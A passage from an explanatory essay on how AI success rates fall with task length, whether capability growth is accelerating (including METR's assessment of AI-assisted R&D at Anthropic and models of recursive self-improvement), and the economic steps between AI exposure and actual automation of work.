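The success rate fell only slightly as tasks got longer. When tasks were ten times longer, the log-odds of success were 0.27 lower, a drop of about 6.6 percentage points at the average success rate. The drop in log-odds was between 0.17 and 0.25 when the researchers allowed for differences between workers, models or occupations. In 11 of the 22 groups of occupations, they found no clear relationship between length and success.

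They also compared larger models with smaller ones, and newer models with older ones. The success rates below are calculated from their published coefficients.

| Models | Slope | 10-minute tasks | 1,000-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 billion parameters | −0.23 | 63% | 52% |
| Over 100 billion parameters | −0.32 | 73% | 58% |
| Released in 2023–24 | −0.28 | 63% | 49% |
| Released in 2025 | −0.27 | 71% | 59% |

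Larger models, which have more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had a bigger advantage on short tasks than on long ones, so their curve is steeper. Newer models improved by a similar amount at both lengths, which moves the curve up without changing its slope. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine the steps, which size alone doesn't provide.

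The screening limits how far these results apply. A task could pass if a model might save a tenth of the time, and the examples then covered only work whose final product is text. Installation, maintenance and repair has the highest success rate of any group, at 69%, because the models answered written questions connected with repairs rather than doing the repairs. GPT-4 selected the tasks without anyone timing the work, and the task lengths are workers' estimates.

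### The same growth at two slopes

For the leading models in the study, the task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. That is faster than the 3.6 months press reports gave for METR's November 2026 results, but the resulting gains are much smaller.

If task lengths double every 2.7 months, they grow 22-fold in a year. With a slope of −0.27 per tenfold increase in length, this adds 0.36 to the log-odds of success, which raises a 60% success rate to about 68%. For METR's tasks, we can estimate the slope from Claude Opus 4.5's first published horizons, which were 27 minutes at 80% success and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%. Between these two points, the log-odds fall by 1.39 while the length grows 10.7-fold, so the slope is about −1.35. If lengths double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, which raises a 50% success rate to about 80%.

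| | Worker ratings | METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.27 | −1.35 |
| Doubling time | 2.7 months | 3.6 months |
| A 50% success rate after one year | 59% | 79% |
| Time to go from 20% to 80% | About 8 years | About 2 years |

A short doubling time can accompany slow progress, because when the curve is nearly flat, raising it slightly moves the point where it crosses 50% far to the right. Mertens and colleagues warn of this and prefer to report changes in success rates. For answers rated 9, they find a doubling time of 1.6 months, but the failure rate takes three to four and a half years to halve.

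Claude Opus 4.5's curve is also unusually flat for METR's tasks. For earlier models, Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons, which implies slopes of about −1.8 to −2.3. Even with these steeper slopes, success on a task of a given length would take 14 to 19 months to rise from 20% to 80%, assuming the same doubling time.

Progress can be fast even when the curve is flat. On the Remote Labor Index, machines did no worse on longer projects, yet the share of projects they completed rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, partly because of better equipment.

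### Why do the slopes differ?

Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope of −1.08 from METR's original data, four times as steep as their own, and test several explanations for the difference. METR's data include tasks that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones changes the slope only to −0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten their curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Combining models of different abilities could also flatten it, but the curves for individual models in their study are mostly no steeper.

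They think the kind of task is a more likely cause. A single bug can make a program useless, whereas a manager may accept a report with one weak paragraph. In their mathematical model, the slope is steeper if longer tasks have many more steps that depend on one another.

The format of the test probably matters more than the subject matter, which can't be the only reason because their slope for computing and mathematical occupations is −0.29, close to the overall figure. METR's agents had to produce programs that worked, while these models wrote up to 700 words for someone to read. The computing examples would take people an average of 20 hours. A short answer can contain a sensible plan for that much programming, but rarely the program itself, and a reader can't test a plan by running it. If workers overlooked more mistakes in answers to long tasks, the true curve would be steeper than the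 measured one. The researchers note that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit rarely cut them short, but those answers still may not have completed the work.

OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks are closer to METR's. The October success rates, 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight, imply a slope of about −1.5. Success varied more with the kind of work than with this doubling in length. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

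### Smooth averages and sudden switches

Average success can rise smoothly even if machines master each task suddenly. Suppose success on 100 tasks of the same length rises from 60% to 68% in a year. The machine may have become slightly more reliable at all of them. Or it may have always succeeded at 60 and always failed at the other 40, and then mastered eight of those. People who do those eight tasks would have seen the machine go from useless to dependable in a year.

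METR's repeated runs suggest that tasks often become automatable in a way closer to sudden than gradual. GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed at about two-thirds of the tasks near its time horizon. Fithian and a co-author, cited by Zhao, found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

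Mertens and colleagues collected only one answer per model for each example, so they can't tell these two kinds of progress apart. Their results are good evidence that machines won't suddenly master all tasks of a particular length. They are weaker evidence that individual workers are unlikely to be caught by surprise, because a worker's tasks may become automatable together for reasons unrelated to length.

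### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar debate earlier about whether models gain abilities suddenly or gradually as they get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On some tests, models did little better than chance until they reached a certain scale, and then improved sharply. Extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted this improvement.

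Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that measures such as exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, can show a jump where the model's underlying predictions improve smoothly. For example, if an answer has 20 words or symbols and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right, raising that chance from 90% to 99% raises the chance of an exact match from about 12% to 82%.

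| Chance of getting each part right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A researcher who counts only fully correct answers would see almost no improvement until the model got about 85% of the parts right, and then a rapid rise. If the researcher gave credit for each part, the same progress would look steady.

This accounts for only some of the reported jumps. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that improvement was continuous under smoother measures for some of the abilities on Wei's list. Du and colleagues later compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of their size, as described in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). On certain tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold, even under smooth measures.

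Another survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score but rises smoothly on a finer one. For automation, that depends on what the user needs. If a single wrong digit makes a bank transfer useless, the jump in correct transfers is real even if accuracy on individual digits rose smoothly. The finer score can still give earlier warning of the jump, although Du's results suggest that it won't always.

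## Whether the growth of machine capability is accelerating

Machines can improve gradually at every task and still improve faster each year. Whether they are depends on what "faster" means. Growth is linear if a quantity rises by the same amount in every period, and exponential if it rises by the same percentage. It is faster than exponential if that percentage keeps rising. The table applies each pattern to a hypothetical machine that starts with a time horizon of one hour.

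| Months | Linear (add one hour) | Exponential (double) | Faster than exponential (×2, ×3, ×4, ×5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 3 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| 12 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| 16 | 5 hours | 16 hours | 120 hours |

In the exponential column, the machine gains more hours in each period than in the one before, so people often call this growth accelerating. Here, acceleration means a rise in the growth rate itself, such as a shorter doubling time or more points a year on an index.

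### The same progress on two scales

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb based on the models METR has tested. Their 80% time horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. At that rate, if the index rises by a steady 15 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months.

| Year | Index score | 80% time horizon |
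|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 155 | 80 minutes |
| 2 | 170 | 11 hours |
| 3 | 185 | 85 hours |

The horizon of this invented model grows by just over an hour in the first year and by about 75 hours in the third, but its doubling time stays constant. Its index score rises by the same number of points each year, so neither column shows acceleration. A chart of the model's pass rate on a fixed test would have a third shape, rising quickly in the middle and flattening out near 100%.

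The number of index points that corresponds to a doubling of the horizon could also change. If it fell to four, the horizon would double every 3.2 months while the index kept rising at 15 points a year. Progress would then have accelerated as measured by the horizon but not by the index. An employer who wants to know which jobs a model could take on would care more about the horizon, which is measured in hours, because an index point has no meaning outside the index.

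### Job automation from 1999 to 2019

Well before today's language models, people predicted that automation would accelerate. The best-known example is Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), Keller Scholl and the economist Robin Hanson looked for signs of an acceleration in 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of US job were between 1999 and 2019. They found no evidence of a revolution in either the amount or the pattern of automation. The job features that best predicted automation also stayed the same over the 20 years.

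The study's data measure what employers used, which can lag behind what machines can do, and they end before language models could do much office work. The study is a good reason to doubt claims that automation was speeding up in the 2010s, but it isn't evidence about the years since.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that people were saying at the time that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, was reaching its limits.

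An analyst can date a break like this by fitting two straight lines that meet at some date, trying every possible date and keeping the one that leaves the smallest errors. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst must also check that the improvement is more than chance would produce. The method gives a single date even if the rate changed gradually. If the scores followed a smooth upward curve, the best break would fall near the middle of the period studied, and a few more years of data would move it. The evidence that progress sped up around 2024 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it sped up in April 2024 specifically.

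Growth in time horizons seems to have sped up at about the same time. When METR introduced the measure, it noted that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to between three and five in 2024, but this was based on only six models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January 2026 update, reports doubling times of about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025 and about three months for those released in 2025 alone.

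Growth since then has been roughly steady. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, Epoch AI estimates that its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI calculates a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index. OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on this version than on Epoch's, so the small difference may come from the choice of tests. The table uses Naam's rule to convert both rates into doubling times.

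| Measure | Models or period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon, original tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR's 50% horizon, revised tasks | 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 8 times |
| METR's 50% horizon, revised tasks | 2025 only | 3 months | 16 times |
| METR's November 2026 results | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| Epoch's index, converted to an 80% horizon | Since late 2024 | 4.3 months | 7 times |
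| OpenAI's index, converted to an 80% horizon | Since August 2025 | 3.7 months | 10 times |

The recent doubling times are all between three and four and a half months, compared with seven months for the longer period. This suggests that growth sped up once, around 2024, with little sign of another speed-up since. The rows are not independent, though, because several of them draw on many of the same models and similar kinds of task.

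AI's help with research probably did not cause the speed-up of 2024. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, popst, points out that the index began to rise faster at least 18 months before programming agents were good enough to help researchers much. He thinks the speed-up came from developers scaling up new and expensive training methods from a very low starting point, which they can do only for a while.

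*METR Time Horizons* makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 1% of its training computing power for reinforcement learning, it can raise that share tenfold to 10%, and tenfold again to 100%. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. The post therefore predicted that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results show no slowdown yet, but the predicted period does not end for another year.

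### Why trend lines disagree

Growth rates calculated from a few uncertain estimates can vary widely. METR estimated a horizon of 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 six months later, which implies a doubling time of 3.4 months. But Opus 4.6's horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, which would put the doubling time anywhere from about a year to about six weeks. METR fits its trends to more than two models, but a trend for 2025 alone still depends heavily on the last few models.

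Changing the tasks can change the trend without any new models. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, a doubling every 6.2 months. On the revised tasks, their horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes, a doubling every 4.9 months. Either task set could be the better guide, but a chart that used the old tasks for GPT-4 and the new ones for GPT-5 would mix the effect of changing the tasks with the models' progress. To avoid this, testers have to run the older models on the new tasks too.

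Whether growth appears to be accelerating also depends on the success threshold. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that horizons at 80% success seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly as developers expanded reinforcement learning, and then return to their earlier growth rate after OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon caused great excitement, lay almost exactly on the straight trend line for 80% horizons. Someone who follows the 80% horizons could reasonably conclude that the fast period had ended by early 2026.

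Saturation, when models pass nearly all of a test, can distort a trend in either direction. Percentage scores flatten out near 100%, which looks like a slowdown. The formula behind Epoch's index corrects for this, but it also magnifies small differences near 100%. On a test with 100 questions, one lucky answer could raise a score from 98% to 99%, which the formula treats as an improvement as large as going from 50% to 67%. Harder tests reduce the problem, since a model's index score then depends less on the tests it has nearly mastered.

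Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for AI than 2-minute ones, so horizons should have grown unusually fast in that range. The leading models mostly passed through it between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when horizons doubled about every 5.6 months. Over the next year, horizons grew from 1 hour to about 12, doubling about every 3.4 months, even though Fithian found that extra length made tasks harder in this range. The uneven difficulty of the tasks therefore makes the recent growth more impressive rather than explaining the speed-up.

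### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a second acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

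METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's scores on AECI, its version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, these scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

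The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

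The unreleased models made a large difference. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR got a higher figure than Anthropic's earlier published estimate of 1.7 times because it added data from newer models. thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule out a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change in the rate, though he concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue for it.

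METR also tried to explain the acceleration. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, an 80% share would mean that AI added about 0.7 and other causes about 0.2.

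Anthropic's staff gave much larger estimates of AI's effect on their own work. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought, and because a faster programmer does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Staff told METR that AI still mostly assisted researchers and rarely contributed entirely on its own.

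### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's findings depended on some of the removed material, and METR was allowed to disclose both this and the removals. METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are largely missing from the report, as is much of its analysis of what might hold back further progress.

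Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He said explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR is independent, so this is more reasonable than relying on Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and might benefit from appearing to improve quickly. But METR's staff disagreed about parts of the evidence, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it. The published benchmark results are fairly good evidence of an acceleration at Anthropic. They are much weaker evidence for the 80% share, because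 they show how fast the models improved but not why.

The acceleration may apply only to tasks that a program or language model can grade, according to a METR warning that Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Naam finds that machine capability in AI companies' own research work is growing much more slowly than benchmarks suggest.

The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress". Progress meets the threshold if it is, or Anthropic expects it to be, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that Anthropic has already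 met it. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the material that Anthropic removed. An estimate of 1.9 with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 is close enough to 2 that Anthropic could honestly have concluded either that it had met the threshold or that it had not.

### Catching up, and one-off gains

A company can speed up by catching up with the leader, without the best available score rising any faster. Suppose the leading developer gains 14 points a year, and a rival starts 8 points behind and draws level in a year. The rival gains 22 points, about 1.6 times the leader's rate. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up like this, and the lower estimate of 1.4 with all developers' models included is consistent with that. A company already in the lead can't gain by catching up, so this explanation will become much weaker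 if Anthropic's models keep improving at the new rate while they lead.

In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson mentions other possibilities, such as a one-time jump, a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning, or developers tuning models to the measures. A one-time jump can look like a faster trend. If an index normally rises by 8 points a year and a new training method adds another 7 points once, the gains over three years might be 8, 15 and 8. Someone who saw only the first two years would think that growth had nearly doubled. Scores kept rising quickly across Anthropic's three newest models, which is evidence against a single jump. But these models cover only a few months, and several one-time gains could arrive close together.

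### Paying more for each step

Developers have also been spending much more. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises their evidence that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and their conclusion that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If spending triples while progress only doubles, each unit of progress costs 50% more, and progress will slow again when spending stops growing so fast.

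This is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved faster, but offers a different explanation for it. Naam notes that it leaves open how much AI itself contributed. The effect of the extra money is also hard to separate from AI's contribution, because part of that money pays for running the AI models that help with research.

The size of AI's share depends partly on how much it has to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Cotra reasons as follows:

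1. Capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the software. If each used to provide half of the growth and compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling software progress through labour alone takes nine times as much labour, because the square root of nine is three.
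3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the faster rate takes more labour still.

Allowing for uncertainty at each step, she estimates a speed-up of research labour of very roughly ten times, close to the 12 times in Anthropic's polls. That agreement gives her estimate little support if the polls are as weak as METR thinks.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that only labour grew faster. A company whose researchers can suddenly test far more ideas has a strong reason to give them more computing power to do it. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

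software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Tripling software progress with no extra R&D compute requires 7.4 times as much labour. If compute rises by the same factor as labour, each only has to triple. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% after accounting for this growth in compute.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments is a separate input, so its finding does not answer Tadepalli's point. However, if Anthropic gave its researchers more compute because AI had made them more productive, AI also indirectly caused the progress that came from the extra compute. Still, if much of the progress depends on compute for experiments, a rule limiting R&D compute would slow progress even at a company with excellent AI researchers. Anthropic has not published figures for its R&D compute over time, which would help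 settle the question.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this feedback loop would keep progress accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. METR's result alone can't show that kind of acceleration, because Anthropic's inputs were still growing.

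Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, which is higher the less training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Improvements in A depend on two feedback effects. Past progress affects how hard the next improvement is to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. The model measures each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

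E = a + (b × c) > 1

where

- a is the direct effect of a 1% rise in A on the rate of improvement
- b is the effect of a 1% rise in AI capability on that rate
- c is the effect of a 1% rise in A on AI capability.

For example, if a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, then E is 0.8. After A grows tenfold, its growth rate falls to 63% of what it was (10^−0.2). If AI becomes twice as useful for research and b rises to 1.6, then E is 1.2 and the same tenfold gain raises the growth rate by 58%. Growth is exactly exponential only if E is 1. Economists have found that a is well below 1 in industries from farming to computer chips, so whether growth accelerates depends on how much the AI loop adds.

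Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual increase since programming agents appeared has been 9% a point. At 15% a point, research productivity would double every five points, and at 9% it would double every eight. By Naam's rule, the 80% time horizon also doubles every five points, so the loop would sustain itself if research productivity at least doubled each time the horizon did.

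The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helped them. Cunningham and colleagues published the figure in September, before METR's investigation, and say it has been rising. The later polls at Anthropic would imply more than 15% if self-reported productivity doubled while the models gained fewer than five points. But such polls are too unreliable to show that the company has crossed the threshold.

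Even if machines did all AI research, progress might not keep accelerating, and could slow down if good ideas became scarce quickly enough. Until research is fully automated, its slowest part can limit the overall speed. If AI did 90% of a research project ten times as fast but people still did the other 10% at the old speed, the project would go about five times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still go only ten times as fast. Compute for experiments or good training data could also become a bottleneck. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times as it learned more and has little confidence in the conclusion.

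Some past improvements may also have depended on growing compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a model design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but very large ones four times as efficient. If compute stopped growing, researchers would miss out on the larger gain, so software alone may achieve less than past progress suggests. Davidson thinks the effect is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do, because training runs grow little in that time.

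How fast AI progresses does not show whether its self-improvement loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how fast research gets harder. In its model, a company with very productive researchers can progress quickly without a self-sustaining loop. A company can also have such a loop before anyone notices its progress speeding up. If companies learn from one another's improvements, the industry as a whole can have a self-sustaining loop even when no single company does.

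The acceleration might also stay within a narrow range of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities an AI needs to improve AI from the broader ones that most paid work requires. A model might get better at finding faster training methods, whose results a program can measure, without getting better at negotiating a contract or running a hospital ward. Scores on AI research would then accelerate while the share of human work that machines could do grew no faster than before.

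## Why less is automated than machines could do

When a patient asks for a repeat prescription, someone at the doctor's office checks the record, decides whether to approve the refill and tells the pharmacy. Researchers rated this in 2023 as a task that a language model could greatly speed up. Yet when Anthropic looked at how people were using its Claude models, it found no sign of anyone using them for it. A task has to pass seven steps before a machine takes it over:

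1. Researchers rate it as exposed, meaning that AI could do it or substantially speed it up.
2. A machine does it in a test.
3. The machine does it reliably enough.
4. The machine costs less than a person, even after someone is paid to check its work.
5. The employer fits the machine into the rest of the job.
6. The law and the employer's own rules permit it.
7. People use it.

### Rating tasks for exposure

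The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 sort O*NET tasks into three groups:

- directly exposed, if a language model alone could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering its quality
- exposed with software, if this would also need extra software built around the model, such as a tool that searches a company's files
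- not exposed.

If an occupation has ten tasks, of which three are directly exposed, four are exposed with software and three are not exposed, its exposure is 30% counting only direct exposure and 70% counting both kinds. Researchers often give tasks that need software half weight, which makes it 50%. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and that 19% had jobs in which at least half were.

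These ratings measure time saved. If a model halves the time a report takes, a person still has to do the other half, so an exposed task may not belong to the overlap at all. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, separate the two questions. They split each O*NET task into about five smaller pieces and had language models from three companies estimate three percentages for it:

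- A, the time that AI could save
- B, the share that AI could complete without a person
- C, the share on which people keep an advantage because it needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement.

The exposure score is the average of A, B and 100 − C. For example, AI might save 60% of the time a tax return takes (A) and complete 30% of it alone (B), while people keep an advantage on 40% (C). The score would then be (60 + 30 + 60)/3, or 50, well above the 30% that AI could complete alone. For A and B, the models also answered a second time, allowing for cost, regulation and how firms are organised, and the researchers kept the more cautious answer. The score therefore already includes some of the later obstacles.

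### How much exposed work people give to AI

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic compared Eloundou and colleagues' ratings with records of how people used Claude. They counted a task as covered if people used Claude for it enough at work. They gave full weight to tasks that people handed over completely and half weight to tasks that people did with Claude. Eloundou and colleagues had rated 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations as within reach of a language model, but observed use covered only 33%. Programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at about 75%, while about 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none.

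The ratings did predict which tasks people would use Claude for. Directly exposed tasks accounted for 68% of use and unexposed ones for 3%. So high exposure seems nearly necessary for use, but it doesn't make use likely.

Because of the weights, coverage would be 33% even if programmers and their colleagues used Claude's help on two-thirds of their tasks and handed over none. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Claude had taken over a third of the work. But the records leave out other companies' models, so total use of AI was higher. The usage data also mostly predate the agents of 2026.

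### Success rates inside AI companies

Many exposed tasks remain unautomated because machines fail at them or succeed too rarely. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, workers would have accepted only 60% of the models' answers without edits, even though the tasks were written and self-contained. AI companies have some of the best data on reliability in real work, because their staff use the newest models all day and the companies can examine what happened.

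OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks to 46% between March and October 2026, but results depended heavily on the kind of work. The table adds two figures, for technical questions and training environments, from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
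| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

A success in such data may still involve a person. According to OpenAI's September post, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding months. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. If agents failed more often in those cases, the published success rates are too high.

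Naam used OpenAI's data, and similar data that Google published with its Gemini Argon model, to estimate how long a task could be before success fell below 80%. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Horizons projected from the models' benchmark scores are much longer, at about six hours for Google (41 times his figure) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times).

Naam's estimate of 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's data alone imply, because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Suppose that 10% of requests fail for these reasons. An agent that succeeds at 80% of the rest has a measured success rate of 72%, so its 80% horizon is the task length at which measured success falls to 72%. This adjustment would nearly double the horizon if success falls with task length as steeply as OpenAI's October figures suggest. Naam says his main conclusions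 hold across the plausible range of adjustments, and a factor of two is small compared with a factor of 33.

A bigger part of the gap may come from the two horizons using different people's time. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. The largest ratio METR found on its own software was 18, which would leave a factor of only about two.

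His claim that horizons at OpenAI are growing much more slowly than forecast has another problem, which is that researchers changed what they delegated. For example, agents' success rate might rise from 60% to 80% at monitoring and from 10% to 25% at writing difficult code. If researchers start by delegating four monitoring jobs for every coding job and end with the opposite mix, overall success falls from 50% to 36%, even though the agents got better at both.

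Changes in the mix of tasks could have distorted the trend at OpenAI in either direction. The September post reports that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would make progress look slower than it was. It also reports notable growth in technical help and monitoring. Agents do well at these tasks, so their growth would make progress look faster than it was. The horizon length in October is less sensitive to such changes. But it covers only tasks that somebody thought worth giving to an agent, so the success rate across all of OpenAI's research would probably be lower.

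### When is a machine cheaper than a person?

An employer saves money by automating a task if

M + C + E < W

where M is the cost of running the machine, C is the cost of checking its work, E is the expected cost of its errors and W is the wage cost of having a person do the task. E includes both redoing the failures that the checker catches and paying for the damage from those she misses.

Suppose a person takes two hours to summarize a contract at $50 an hour, so W is $100. A machine produces a summary for $4 and gets it right 80% of the time. A person checks each machine summary in half an hour and catches 90% of the bad ones, which she then redoes from scratch. Each bad summary she misses costs the firm $500.

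| Case | Running | Checking | Redoing | Missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $4 | $25 | $18 | $10 | $57 |
| The machine is free to run | $0 | $25 | $18 | $10 | $53 |
| Checking takes an hour and a half | $4 | $75 | $18 | $10 | $107 |
| A missed error costs $5,000 | $4 | $25 | $18 | $100 | $147 |
| A missed error costs $5,000, but the machine is right 95% of the time | $4 | $25 | $4.50 | $25 | $58.50 |

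The machine is worth using at a total cost of $57, but not at $107 or $147. Making it free would barely lower the total, because most of the cost comes from checking and errors. A more reliable machine can be worth using even if it costs more to run. The firm could also skip the check, but its expected cost would then be $104 ($4 plus a one-in-five chance of losing $500).

People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison adds the cost of their errors to W. If a person would make a $5,000 mistake once in 100 summaries, the human cost rises to $150, and even the $147 machine is slightly cheaper.

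The test also explains how agents that fail half the time can still be valuable. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. If a program crashes or a training curve looks wrong, an expert may notice in seconds and discard the work. Other failures take longer to find, and some researchers complained of "AI slop" that they had to review closely before running it on a larger scale.

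### The bakery problem

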